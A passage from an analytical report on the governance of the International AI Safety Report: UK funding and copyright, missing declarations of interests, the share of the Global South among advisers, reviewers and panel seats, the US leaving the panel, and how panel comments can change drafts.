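The UK government also employs most of the report's Secretariat. In January 2025, eight of the ten Secretariat staff worked at the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) and two at Mila. In 2026, nine worked at AISI, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, and five at Mila. Mila's share rose from 20% to 36%. AISI describes itself as a research organisation within DSIT, so its staff work for the ministry that pays for the report. Three of the eight AISI staff from the first edition stayed for the second, as did both people from Mila.

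Under the UK government's 2024 rules, the Secretariat coordinates edits after the panel has commented and advises Bengio on making the report suitable for policymakers. It has no right to decide on wording, but these duties give its staff some opportunity to influence a draft.

The British state also owns the text. The 2024 rules made the interim report and the first full edition Crown copyright, and the 2026 edition is too. This has limited practical effect because both full editions are under the Open Government Licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt the text as long as they credit the source. Ownership would matter more if the UK wanted to delay or withhold an edition, because the rules have no clause on who decides whether to publish.

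Both editions, however, promise the writers full discretion over the content. In the foreword to the January 2025 edition, Bengio thanked the UK for its support and added that it had been important that the government agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists writing the report. The rules likewise give the UK no power to approve or change the text.

On its web page for the first edition, the UK government wrote that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". That can't be literally true, because the same page describes how the Chair and writers considered comments from industry and civil society and included them where needed. Officials also commented through the panel, where the UK's nominee was DSIT's chief scientific adviser. The claim fits the rules if "influence" means control, and nothing in either edition suggests that the UK overruled the writers.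 But the review process exists to produce comments that change the draft, which is also a form of influence.

### Declarations of interest

One principle in the 2024 rules is that reports should be transparent about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". Neither full edition has a section declaring interests. Their contributor pages give names and affiliations, and their tables of contents list a glossary, a citation guide and references after the conclusion, but no entry for interests.

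The word "interest" would normally cover grants, shares, paid advice and recent jobs as well as a current employer. Printing each person's employer therefore satisfies the principle only on a generous reading, though the employer is often the most important interest. The organisers may have collected the other information privately, which could have helped them manage conflicts but would not have made the report transparent about them.

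Some interests are not financial. The Chair's note in the January 2025 edition uses a chart of AI test results to argue that progress may be speeding up, and the chart's sources include Epoch AI, which employed two of that edition's writers. Citing Epoch is not improper, since it is one of the main suppliers of data on the subject. Readers can find the overlap by comparing the chart's sources with the contributor list, but a declaration would make that unnecessary.

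DSIT's notice for the Mila contract confirms that the department prepared a separate conflicts assessment but doesn't describe what it covered. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), a commentary on Bengio's public roles, reports that a member of the House of Lords asked the government to publish the assessment or a summary. The minister replied that procurement law required only confirmation that an assessment existed.

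Kahl also traces a second financial link. The AI Security Institute, which supplies most of the report's Secretariat, was funding LawZero, a non-profit founded by the report's Chair, Bengio. The money comes from the Alignment Project, a research fund that the institute runs with £27 million from government, industry and philanthropic partners. Bengio joined the fund's advisory board in July 2025. By February 2026, the fund's 60 projects included a LawZero project led by Bengio, with a grant of up to £697,756 over 21 months.

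In its answer to another Lords question, the government said that the advisory board had no role in choosing which projects to fund. The grant went to LawZero for staff costs and overheads and was not a payment to Bengio. According to Kahl, the answer did not address what interests board members had declared or whether anyone had stepped aside from particular discussions. Kahl presents these as questions for the institutions and does not accuse Bengio of wrongdoing.

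The 2026 edition lists LawZero beside Bengio's name, and the government announced the project publicly, but the report's contributor pages do not show that the two were connected.

The British government has disclosed far more about the case of Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA. In September 2026 he took a job at Anthropic and then resigned from the agency. The minister responsible for ARIA wrote to a parliamentary committee to explain how officials were handling the overlap until he left in November (McDonald, 2026). Clifford had to stay out of decisions that could disproportionately benefit Anthropic, and ARIA had to report to the ministry every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards. Clifford's new job became public seven months after the second edition, so it has no bearing on what Wheeler wrote there.

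Even bodies that collect declarations of interests don't always publish them. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio now co-chairs, assessed its members' declarations before their nomination, according to Kahl. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticises the panel for naming its donors without giving amounts and for leaving individual members' interests out of its first report. For the safety report, the size of the UK's contracts with Mila is public, but readers can find out little about a writer's other interests beyond the name of an employer.

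## The senior advisers and the outside reviewers

In both editions, about one in six senior advisers worked at an institution in the Global South. The number of Global South organisations that reviewed drafts rose from four in the first edition to about ten in the second. Participation therefore widened, but only among those who comment on the text. Just one of the 33 writers in 2026 had an employer in the Global South.

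### The senior advisers by country and sector

These counts follow the lists from the UK government for January 2025 and from Bengio and colleagues for February 2026.

| Employer country | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 11 |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 4 |
| Rest of Europe | 5 | 4 |
| Canada | 1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 2 |
| Brazil | 1 | 1 |
| Chile | 1 | 1 |
| Nigeria | 1 | 0 |
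| South Korea | 1 | 0 |
| International body | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 24 |

The four-region share was 25 of 32 (78%) in the first edition and 20 of 24 (83%) in the second, both well below the writers' 93% and 97%.

Four advisers from the Global South served on both editions: Teresa Ludermir at the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil, Alvaro Soto at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang at Tsinghua University. A fifth, Olubayo Adekanmbi of the Nigerian company EqualyzAI, served only in 2025. Advisers from the Global South made up 16% of all advisers in 2025 and 17% in 2026, or 12.5% in both years under the income definition.

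This tiny increase depends on how one person is counted, so it is safest to say that the share hardly moved. Pascale Fung counts under the US in 2025 because of her later job at Meta, but she had long been a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Counting her there would raise the 2025 share to 6 of 32, or 19%, and turn the increase into a slight fall.

The advisers changed much less than the writers did. Of the 32 advisers to the first edition, 23 stayed, and they made up the whole group for the two key updates in late 2025. Bengio then added only one adviser, Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, in time for the second full edition. After Adekanmbi left, no adviser worked for an African institution. No adviser to either full edition worked for an institution in South or Southeast Asia.

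| Sector | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 21 | 17 |
| Research institutes | 4 | 4 |
| Non-profits and professional associations | 3 | 3 |
| Companies | 2 | 0 |
| Government bodies | 1 | 0 |
| International bodies | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 24 |

The research institutes include Responsible AI UK, a publicly funded research programme that could equally go in the university row. Universities and research institutes together employed 78% of the advisers in 2025 and 88% in 2026, compared with 58% of the 2026 writers who had a listed employer. The two company employees in 2025 are Fung and Adekanmbi, who are counted by their later jobs.

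### Jane Munga and Vidushi Marda

Two of the advisers who count under the US do much of their work on other parts of the world.

Jane Munga is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, where she leads research on technology policy in Africa. The Carnegie Endowment's biography, *Jane Munga*, says she previously advised the Kenyan government on digital policy and speaks Kikuyu, Swahili and English. Her degrees are all from American institutions. The biography doesn't give her nationality, but it presents her role as a senior adviser to the report as part of "foregrounding African priorities in global digital governance". A count by employer would understate this claim to speak for the region, though the claim describes an aim rather than a specific change to the report's text.

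Both editions list Vidushi Marda at AI Collaborative, a non-profit that Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Collaborative* (2025) places in Redwood City, California. InfluenceWatch's *AI Collaborative* says the non-profit belongs to the Omidyar Group, the network of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. But Data & Society's *Vidushi Marda* describes Marda as an independent lawyer who co-directs another non-profit, REAL ML, and has researched machine learning in India, China and Myanmar. Marda has also worked on the EU's AI Act and on UN resolutions about privacy. An older profile, the Carnegie Endowment's *Vidushi Marda*, lists a nonresident post at Carnegie India and a job at Article 19, a human rights organisation. None of these pages gives Marda's nationality or says where Marda lives.

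Counting both people by the region they specialise in would raise the Global South share to 7 of 32 (22%) in 2025 and 6 of 24 (25%) in 2026. This would be a reasonable measure of expertise, but a poor measure of whether African or Indian institutions took part. It would also be unfair to count only these two people this way, since other advisers at American and European universities may study poorer countries too.

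Carnegie reviewed the drafts and also employed Scott Singer, one of the second edition's writers. Its web page for the report by Bengio and colleagues has the byline "By Scott Singer and Jane Munga", which does not distinguish their roles.

### Which organisations reviewed the drafts

The first full edition, from 2025, names 19 civil society organisations and 14 companies as reviewers. The second, from 2026, names 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies. Twelve of the civil society organisations are new, and only one from 2025 is no longer listed, a temporary expert group that the Australian government had set up. Lelapa AI, Shutterstock and Zhipu are also no longer listed, and seven other companies were added.

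The lists don't give countries, so those below are inferred from what is known about each organisation. The table includes every reviewer that appears to be based in the Global South.

| Reviewer | Country | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Law and Innovation / Certa Foundation | Rwanda | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes |
| Lelapa AI | South Africa | Yes | No |
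| Zhipu | China | Yes | No |
| African Centre for Technology Studies | Kenya | No | Yes |
| Qhala | Kenya | No | Yes |
| Digital Umuganda | Rwanda | No | Yes |
| Digital Futures Lab | India | No | Yes |
| NASSCOM | India | No | Yes |
| AI Safety Asia | Philippines | No | Yes |
| Equiano Institute | Unclear, probably in Africa | No | Yes |
| HumAIn | Probably Saudi Arabia | No | Yes |

The moderator of the Internet Governance Forum's *AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* (2025) introduced Shikoh Gitau, Qhala's chief executive, as a speaker from the Kenyan private sector. Digital Futures Lab studies the effects of technology in India and other developing countries, according to *Urvashi Aneja*, IIT Madras' profile of its founder. Amonimo (2025) reported in *African Centre for Technology Studies Launches Dedicated AI Institute* that the centre, a research body in Nairobi,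 opened the institute in July 2025.

The 2026 edition wrongly lists NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry, under civil society. Ten News' *Nasscom calls for practical implementation of AI governance* describes it as an "industry body". Moving it would leave the Global South total unchanged but reduce the number of civil society groups in that total by one.

AI Safety Asia is located in Manila, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Asia (AISA)*, but it issues its press releases from Hong Kong. Its chief executive advises a degree programme at a Hong Kong university and founded a charity in the city, according to the World Economic Forum's *Tsoi Mang Hin*. Both places count as Global South under the main definition, but Hong Kong does not under the income definition.

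The Equiano Institute calls itself a research lab "for Africa and the Global South" but does not say what city it is based in. In an undated progress report to funders, it said volunteers did all its research. HumAIn is most likely Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company.

| Measure | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing organisations | 33 | 48 |
| In the Global South | 4 | 10 |
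| Global South share | 12% | 21% |
| Share under the income definition | 12% | 19% |
| Four-region share | 61% | 52% |

Under the income definition, the Gulf companies no longer count as Global South, but a Turkish association that reviewed both editions does. Leaving out both Equiano and HumAIn would give 8 of 48, or 17%, in 2026. The EON Institute (on both lists) and the HumAIne Foundation (only in 2026) are too obscure to place, so they count as outside the Global South here. If both belonged in it, the shares would be 15% in the earlier edition and 25% in 2026. The share rises between editions under all of these changes.

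Five of the ten Global South reviewers in 2026 are African, if Equiano counts as African, compared with two of four a year earlier. Australia alone also had five, counting the four contributors named on the Australian government's page about the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues, and The Ethics Centre in Sydney. No reviewer whose country can be identified is from Latin America. Zhipu, the only Chinese company among the reviewers, left, and no organisation from mainland China replaced it.

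### The individual reviewers

The 2026 edition lists its 71 individual reviewers without their affiliations. Some are easy to recognise, such as the economist David Autor of MIT and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind, but counting the reviewers by employer would require looking up each one.

Including these 71 reviewers could eliminate the increase in the Global South's share. If none of them worked there, the Global South's share of all 119 named reviewers would be 8%. The 2025 edition has no comparable list, only special thanks to seven people and organisations, one of which was Concordia AI in Beijing. Adding those seven makes the Global South's 2025 share 5 of 40, or 12.5%. About five of the 71 would have to work in the Global South for the 2026 share to match that. The comparison is rough because the 2025 edition may have had individual reviewers who weren't named.

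The number of Global South organisations reviewing the report more than doubled, but it is uncertain whether they supplied a larger share of the comments, because an organisation may send anything from a paragraph to 30 pages.

### How reviewers were found

The AI Forum New Zealand, an industry and research association, wrote that it was one of "only 80 organisations globally" invited to contribute to the 2025 edition. The published list has 33. The other 47 may have declined, missed the deadline or commented without wanting to be named. If many of them were in the Global South, the region's low share in 2025 would partly reflect who had the time and staff to respond, not only whom the organisers invited. Equiano relies on volunteers, which suggests that a small organisation might find it hard to review a long technical draft.

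Every organisation in the 2026 list whose country can be identified comes from one of the 30 nations entitled to a seat on the panel. The 2025 list had one exception, Lelapa AI from South Africa. Governments or their nominees may have suggested reviewers from their own countries. India's case offers slight evidence of this, because Aneja of Digital Futures Lab is also an associate research fellow at IIT Madras, where India's 2025 nominee works. But the organisers might have looked for reviewers in the participating countries themselves, which would produce the same pattern.

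*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) has contributors from the University of Cape Town, Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana, and South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council, and one from Equiano. South Africa and Ghana have no panel seats, and neither list of reviewers includes the two universities or the research council.

### The AI companies

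Anthropic, Cohere, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both full editions. OpenAI, the Korean companies LG AI Research and Naver, and the Italian company Domyn are listed as reviewers only for the second.

These companies have a direct interest in the text. For example, the second key update by Bengio and colleagues discusses extra safeguards that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had put on new models because they could not rule out misuse for biological weapons. All three then reviewed the February 2026 edition, which covers the same events. It makes sense to ask them because they know things about their models that outsiders don't and can catch factual mistakes. But they may also want the report to describe their safeguards more favorably. Without seeing their comments, readers can't tell whether the companies mostly corrected mistakes or pushed for a more favorable description.

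The companies from the Global South are a mixed group too. G42, based in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, if it is the reviewer, are large businesses with state backing. Digital Umuganda, which builds language technology for Kinyarwanda and other African languages, is much more like a small research group. Civil society reviewers can also have industry ties. Equiano, for example, told its funders that it was supporting OpenAI's work on African languages.

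### What reviewers can and cannot do

If Digital Umuganda thought a draft understated how often AI models make mistakes in Kinyarwanda, it could point to studies, suggest a sentence and explain why the problem matters in Rwanda. A writer might then cite the studies, which would improve the final text. But if the writer disagreed or ran out of space, Digital Umuganda would have no formal way to object.

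The UK government's 2024 rules don't mention outside reviewers. Members of the government-nominated panel may ask for a remaining disagreement to be noted in the report, but the rules don't give this right to senior advisers or reviewers. Advisers are still in a better position than reviewers, because they have a continuing role. The publication record of the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues also credits advisers as authors, while reviewers get only a line in the acknowledgements.

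Timing further limits reviewers' influence, because civil society groups and companies did not come in until the consolidated draft. By then the writers have already decided which risks get a section, how long it is and which studies it starts from, though reviewers can still argue with those choices.

The key updates had even less outside review, judging by their acknowledgements. The first update by Bengio and colleagues thanks five individuals for comments, the second thanks three, and neither names a reviewing organisation. The updates still listed the panel and the four senior advisers at Global South institutions, but the groups that widened participation in February 2026 had no visible part in them.

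### What the reviewers have said about their comments

The fullest public account comes from New Zealand, which is not in the Global South. Because the process was confidential, the AI Forum set up an eight-person subcommittee to write its response to the 2025 draft. The subcommittee broadly supported the report. It argued that Māori and other indigenous peoples often suffer more from some AI risks, partly because datasets represent them poorly, and asked for support for languages with little training data. It also commented on privacy, intellectual property, misinformation and the combination of AI with robotics.

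The account doesn't include which suggestions the writers accepted. The 2025 edition has sections on bias, privacy and copyright, but that is weak evidence of influence because the interim report already covered bias and privacy. All three subjects were outside the scope of the 2026 edition, even though the AI Forum reviewed it too. Bengio wrote in the foreword that the narrower scope followed "extensive consultation", but he did not say who was consulted, so it is unclear whether the AI Forum had a chance to object.

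None of the Global South organisations that joined in 2026 seems to have published its comments. AI Safety Asia (2026) came closest to discussing its involvement, in a press release about the summit in India. It had co-hosted a launch reception for the report with Canada's High Commission, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila. In the release, it summarises the findings and says that countries in Asia and the wider Global South need rules that fit their own institutions, but it doesn't mention reviewing a draft.

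Some of these groups are concerned that review alone is not enough. Digital Futures Lab belongs to a network of five organisations from Africa, India and Latin America. The Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa describes the network as a response to a gap in AI safety, and argues that the institutions that shape safety standards are still "overwhelmingly based in the Global North".

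## The government-nominated panel: seats, nominees and turnover

The Global South has a much larger share of the Expert Advisory Panel than of the writers or senior advisers. In January 2025, Global South governments filled 12 of the panel's 30 national seats (40%), while institutions in the Global South employed two of the 30 writers and five of the 32 senior advisers. Those 12 had seats because the UK had invited them to the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. No other country has gained a seat since, and by February 2026 the United States was no longer on the panel.

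### How countries got their seats

After the summit, a minister promised the UK Parliament an "inclusive" panel of representatives from the countries taking part. The UK government's 2024 rules likewise gave a seat to each nation "present" at Bletchley Park, but its membership list, updated in July 2025, refers to the 30 nations "invited" there.

The later wording is more accurate. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit*, a list of confirmed guests from the day before the event, has 27 governments besides the host's, including New Zealand but not Chile. The signatories of the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) include Chile but not New Zealand. Together the two lists give 29 countries. Mexico is on neither, so it was presumably invited but did not attend.

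Countries did not have to sign the declaration to get a seat either. New Zealand joined it in October 2024, almost nine months after the UK announced a panel that included a New Zealander.

In the press release that launched the panel, the UK government called the 30 countries "leading AI nations" but gave no criterion for choosing them. In the same release, Bengio said the countries behind the declaration would all "have a hand in its writing". For most of them this could only mean commenting on drafts, since 22 of the 30 had no institution represented among the writers of either full edition.

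Most developing countries have never had a seat. The Group of 77 has more than 130 members, and fewer than one in ten is on the panel. Three of Africa's 54 countries have seats (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda), but South Africa and Egypt do not. India is the only country from South Asia, and Central Asia, the Caribbean and the Pacific islands have no seats. The panel looks more representative by population, because the 12 developing countries on it have more than half the population of the Global South, with about 2.9 billion people in India and China alone. But a nominee from India can't be expected to know how AI affects Bangladesh or Ghana.

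International organisations fill little of this gap. UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, to which nearly every country belongs, were among the seven multilateral bodies on the Bletchley guest list, but neither got a seat. Besides the UN, the organisations with seats are the EU and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Six EU countries have their own nominee as well as the EU's. The African Union has no nominee, although its human rights commission was on the guest list, under academia and civil society. The UN's nominee, Amandeep Gill, is therefore the only panel member whose organisation includes the countries without seats.

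Using the guest list made sense in early 2024, because the interim report was due within months and the invited governments already knew about the project. It is harder to justify for the second full edition, published more than two years after the summit. Under the 2024 rules, the organisers should re-evaluate the panel's membership after each AI Safety Summit. Summits followed in Seoul and Paris, but the only new seat was the OECD's. The panel already has more than 30 members, so the organisers may reasonably have decided that adding countries would make it unmanageable. The United Nations avoided this problem by drawing the 40 members of its own scientific panel from all five of its regions, without giving each country a seat.

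### The 30 national seats

The next table uses the UK government's contributor list for the January 2025 report, the last edition for which all 30 countries had a nominee. "Research" covers universities and research institutes. "Government" includes ministries, public agencies and official advisory bodies. The income groups are the World Bank's.

| Group | Country | Income | Nominee | Listed employer or post | Sector |
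|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global South | Brazil | Upper middle | André de Carvalho | University of São Paulo | Research |
| Global South | Chile | High | Raquel Pezoa | Federico Santa María Technical University | Research |
| Global South | China | Upper middle | Yi Zeng | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Research |
| Global South | India | Lower middle | Balaraman Ravindran | IIT Madras | Research |
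| Global South | Indonesia | Upper middle | Hammam Riza | KORIKA | Other |
| Global South | Kenya | Lower middle | Nusu Mwamanzi | ICT ministry | Government |
| Global South | Nigeria | Lower middle | Olubunmi Ajala | Communications ministry | Government |
| Global South | Philippines | Lower middle | Dominic Ligot | CirroLytix | Company |
| Global South | Rwanda | Low | Crystal Rugege | Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution | Other |
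| Global South | Saudi Arabia | High | Fahad Albalawi | Data and AI authority | Government |
| Global South | Singapore | High | Denise Wong | Infocomm Media Development Authority | Government |
| Global South | United Arab Emirates | High | Marwan Alserkal | Ministry of Cabinet Affairs | Government |
| Four regions | Canada | High | Mona Nemer | Chief Science Advisor | Government |
| Four regions | France | High | Guillaume Avrin | National AI coordination office | Government |
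| Four regions | Germany | High | Antonio Krüger | German Research Center for AI | Research |
| Four regions | Ireland | High | Ciarán Seoighe | Research Ireland | Government |
| Four regions | Italy | High | Andrea Monti | Legal expert for an undersecretary of state | Government |
| Four regions | Netherlands | High | Haroon Sheikh | Scientific Council for Government Policy | Government |
| Four regions | Spain | High | Nuria Oliver | ELLIS Alicante | Research |
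| Four regions | Switzerland | High | Christian Busch | Economic affairs department | Government |
| Four regions | Ukraine | Upper middle | Oleksii Molchanovskyi | Expert committee on AI | Government |
| Four regions | United Kingdom | High | Chris Johnson | DSIT | Government |
| Four regions | United States | High | Saif M. Khan | Department of Commerce | Government |
| Other | Australia | High | Bronwyn Fox | University of New South Wales | Research |
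| Other | Israel | High | Ziv Katzir | Israel Innovation Authority | Government |
| Other | Japan | High | Hiroaki Kitano | Sony Group | Company |
| Other | Mexico | Upper middle | José Ramón López Portillo | LobsterTel | Company |
| Other | New Zealand | High | Gill Jolly | Business and innovation ministry | Government |
| Other | South Korea | High | Kyoung Mu Lee | Seoul National University | Research |
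| Other | Türkiye | Upper middle | Ahmet Halit Hatip | Industry and technology ministry | Government |

The Global South had 12 seats, the four regions had 11, and other countries had seven. Counting Türkiye as European would give the four regions 12 seats and other countries six. The four regions' share of seats was 37%, compared with 93% for the writers of the same edition.

Of the 30 countries on the panel, 19 were high-income, six upper-middle-income, four lower-middle-income and one low-income. The 11 low- and middle-income countries had 37% of the seats, but most of them were upper-middle-income countries, such as China and Brazil. Rwanda was the only one of the world's roughly 25 low-income countries on the panel.

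### Officials, researchers and company executives

More than half of the national nominees worked for governments, and the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated their own officials.

| Sector | Global South | Other countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| Research | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Company | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Other | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 18 | 30 |

Officials made up 42% of the nominees from the Global South and 67% of the rest. When the Global South is defined by income, the gap is a little wider, at 36% (4 of 11) and 68% (13 of 19).

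This comparison depends on a few uncertain placements. Riza's and Rugege's organisations are in the "other" row, but both may be close to their governments. The interim report listed Rugege at a "National Center for AI and Innovation Policy", which sounds like a public body. Sheikh, Monti and Molchanovskyi are counted as officials but could count as researchers or outside experts. The interim report listed Monti at an Italian university. Moving all five would make officials 58% of the Global South's nominees and 50% of the others, which reverses the result. So there is no good evidence that governments in the Global South were more or less inclined than others to send officials.

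There is a clearer difference within the Global South. Its four researchers came from Brazil, Chile, China and India, all countries with large or well-established universities. None of the three African nominees worked at a university. Kenya and Nigeria nominated ministry staff, and Rwanda the head of a policy centre.

A ministry official and a professor are likely to be useful in different ways. The official can ask colleagues who deal with labour, telecoms or security to look at a draft, and later take the findings to policymakers. Panel members are also supposed to promote the report at home, which is easier from inside a ministry. But officials answer to ministers, so their comments may reflect what their government would like the evidence to show. They may also have less time to check technical claims, and the main text of the first edition ran to more than 200 pages.

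Researchers are better placed to notice that a draft has missed or misread a relevant study, especially one from their own region. However, they may lack the influence with their governments that the role calls for. Nuria Oliver, a scientist who directs the Spanish research institute ELLIS Alicante, also had a diplomatic role. The institute's *Nuria Oliver joins International Scientific Expert Advisory Panel on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) describes the same duty to share the findings with policymakers.

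The organisers never fully settled whether nominees are experts or delegates. The panel's name suggests they are experts, but the rules call them "nominated representatives" of nations. The distinction may not matter much for a nominated professor, but a ministry official will find it harder to comment on a draft only as an individual.

Job titles are a poor guide to expertise. The July 2025 list describes Jolly and Johnson as chief science advisers in their ministries and Nemer as chief science adviser to the whole Canadian government. None of the five Global South officials on that list has a comparable title. Nigeria's Ajala, for example, was a technical adviser to a minister, and the UAE's nominee by then was an associate project manager. But the interim report gives both Ajala and Saudi Arabia's Albalawi the title "Dr.", so at least some of these officials probably have research training.

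Three of the nominees worked for companies, which is odd because Mila barred company employees from writing for the interim report. Governments, however, can nominate them to the panel. Japan's nominee, Kitano, was chief technology officer of Sony, which was itself invited to the Bletchley summit. The other two worked for much less well-known firms.

### Who left and who stayed

The panel has been more stable than the writing team. Of its 33 members in January 2025, 25 (76%) were still on it in February 2026, compared with 13 of the 30 writers (43%). The table shows every seat that changed hands between May 2024 and February 2026. Each of the other 24 seats had the same member throughout.

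| Seat | May 2024 | January 2025 | July 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Mary Kerema (interim) | Nusu Mwamanzi | Mary Kerema | Mary Kerema |
| United Arab Emirates | Marwan Alserkal | Marwan Alserkal | Noora AlMalek | Noora AlMalek |
| Philippines | Dominic Ligot | Dominic Ligot | Vacant | New nominee |
| Australia | Bronwyn Fox | Bronwyn Fox | Vacant | Liming Zhu |
| France | Guillaume Avrin | Guillaume Avrin | Guillaume Avrin | New nominee |
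| Ireland | Ciarán Seoighe | Ciarán Seoighe | Ciarán Seoighe | New nominee |
| United Kingdom | Angela McLean | Chris Johnson | Chris Johnson | Chris Johnson |
| United States | Saif M. Khan | Saif M. Khan | Abby Warren | None |
| OECD | No seat | Jerry Sheehan | Audrey Plonk | Audrey Plonk |

Nominees from the Global South were about as likely to stay as the others. Nine of the 12 who served in January 2025 were still on the panel a year later, compared with 14 of the 18 from other countries. Ajala and Rugege served on all three editions, as did the nominees of Brazil, Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Singapore. These nine had more experience of the process than most of the people who drafted the second edition, 20 of whom were new.

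Kenya's seat changed hands twice, both times between officials at the ICT ministry. Kerema held it on an interim basis in 2024, Mwamanzi held it for the first full edition, and Kerema was back by July 2025. The UAE also replaced its official with one from a different office.

The Philippines and Australia had nobody on the panel when the UK government updated its list on July 4, 2025. The second edition was still being planned, a phase that Bengio and colleagues date from February to July 2025. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, includes helping to shape the scope among the panel's tasks, so either country may have missed some of the discussion of which subjects to drop. The list doesn't show how long the seats had been empty, and both countries had nominees again by the following February, so they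 could have commented on the later drafts.

Australia's replacement was Liming Zhu of CSIRO, the national science agency, according to the Australian government's page on the 2026 edition. An OECD profile, *Liming Zhu*, also lists Zhu as a professor at the University of New South Wales, where Fox had worked. The other three newcomers in the publication record by Bengio and colleagues are Leandro Angelo Aguirre, Jonathan Collas and Aoife McLysaght. By elimination, they fill the French, Irish and Philippine seats, but the record does not match names to countries.

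Of the other 26 national nominees in 2026, 14 were officials, eight were researchers, two worked for companies and two were classed as "other". Officials made up between 48% and 59% of all 29 national nominees, depending on where the three newcomers work. Their share was 57% in the first edition, so the balance probably changed little.

### The American seat

Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce was the United States' nominee for both the interim report and the first full edition. In July 2025 the UK government's list included a new US nominee, Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel for AI and technology in the same department. The 2026 edition lists neither Warren nor the United States.

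Bengio told TIME in February 2026 that the US had commented on earlier versions of the report but declined to sign the final one. He did not say why, and the Department of Commerce did not respond to the magazine's questions.

The documents fit this account of a late departure. The first key update, published by the UK government in October 2025, still described a panel with representatives from 30 countries, as did the second update, by Bengio and colleagues, on November 25. If these descriptions were current, the US left the panel between November 25 and February 3, when the full edition was published. But they may have been standard wording that nobody had checked, in which case the US could have left earlier.

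Donald Trump's administration seems to have taken part for a while and sent comments before declining to put its name to the result, so the change of president doesn't fully explain what happened. The first full edition appeared nine days after Trump took office, so Khan's role in it dates from the Biden administration, but Warren joined the list almost six months into Trump's term.

The US may have objected to the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international commitments generally, since it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. The second explanation seems somewhat more likely, because staying on the panel would have committed the US to very little. The 2026 edition makes no policy recommendations and, according to its disclaimer, does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. A government with a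 narrower complaint could also have asked for its disagreement to be noted, as the 2024 rules allowed. But this is speculation, and an administration that disliked the report's focus on risk might not have wanted to appear in it at all.

The US still takes part in some international discussions of AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that it joined one of the summer 2026 meetings at working level, and that a White House adviser spoke there about adoption and economic growth. The meeting took place after the second edition came out, so it is only weak evidence about the earlier decision.

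The second edition makes the American absence easy to miss. The first edition described a panel from "30 countries" and three organisations. The second edition's wording is "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is correct only if the 29 countries and three organisations are counted together. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) has almost the same phrase, which a journalist could easily read as more than 30 countries. The abstract of the publication record gives the number of countries as 29.

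Losing the United States barely affects the panel's balance. The Global South's share of national seats rose from 40% to 41%, though it gained no seats, and the four-region share fell from 37% to 34%. The loss matters more for whether the findings are acted on, because most of the leading AI developers are American and the US government no longer has a nominee whose job includes promoting the report in Washington.

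People at American institutions, however, remained heavily involved in producing the report. In 2026, 11 of the 31 writers with a listed employer worked for American institutions, as did 11 of the 24 senior advisers. None of these 22 people spoke for the US government, and some may well disagree with its AI policy. But they could draft text or advise the writers throughout the process, which is a larger role than a government gets by nominating one person to a panel of 32.

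In nine of the panel's 12 Global South countries, including India, Kenya and Nigeria, no institution employed a writer or senior adviser of the 2026 edition. The government nominees were therefore the only contributors it credited from institutions in those countries. Defining the Global South by income gives nine of 11. If Kenya's government had withdrawn, as the US government did, the edition would have credited nobody from a Kenyan institution.

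## What Global South nominees could change in the drafts, and what they did change

Nothing in the three editions ties a change in the text to a nominee from the Global South. The only printed objections came from Ireland's nominee, in May 2024. But the organisers did not print the panel's comments or the writers' replies, so a nominee from Kenya or Brazil could have improved many pages without the editions showing it. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from the rules, official statements, differences between the editions, and nominees' public comments.

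### From a comment to the printed page

The UK government's 2024 rules set out the steps by which a nominee's comment could reach the text.

1. The panel should meet at least twice during the preparation of each report. Bengio chairs the meetings, and members give feedback on drafts.
2. The Secretariat collates the panel's comments and coordinates the edits that follow.
3. Bengio and the Secretariat try to bring the members to a consensus on the content.
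4. If the members still disagree after the meetings, Bengio decides.
5. The panel receives a near-final version. Members who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

Nominees can therefore comment but have no veto. The rules contain nothing about votes, quorums, minutes or deadlines, and Bengio does not have to explain why he rejected a comment. The consensus in the third step is among panel members, so even a unanimous panel could not make him change a draft.

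The Philippine nominee, for example, might think a draft had too little on call centres, which employ many people in the Philippines and where AI can do some of the work. The nominee could ask for a section on outsourcing at an early meeting and again in comments on the draft. If Bengio thought the section on labour markets was enough, the most the nominee could get would be a printed note that the Philippines' nominee had wanted more.

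However, the right to a note may be more useful than it seems. Bengio wanted a shared international understanding of AI, and a page of complaints from governments would undermine that, so he had a reason to settle small problems before they became notes. The threat of a note is probably much weaker for big requests, because a new section might take the writers weeks, while a note takes only a few lines.

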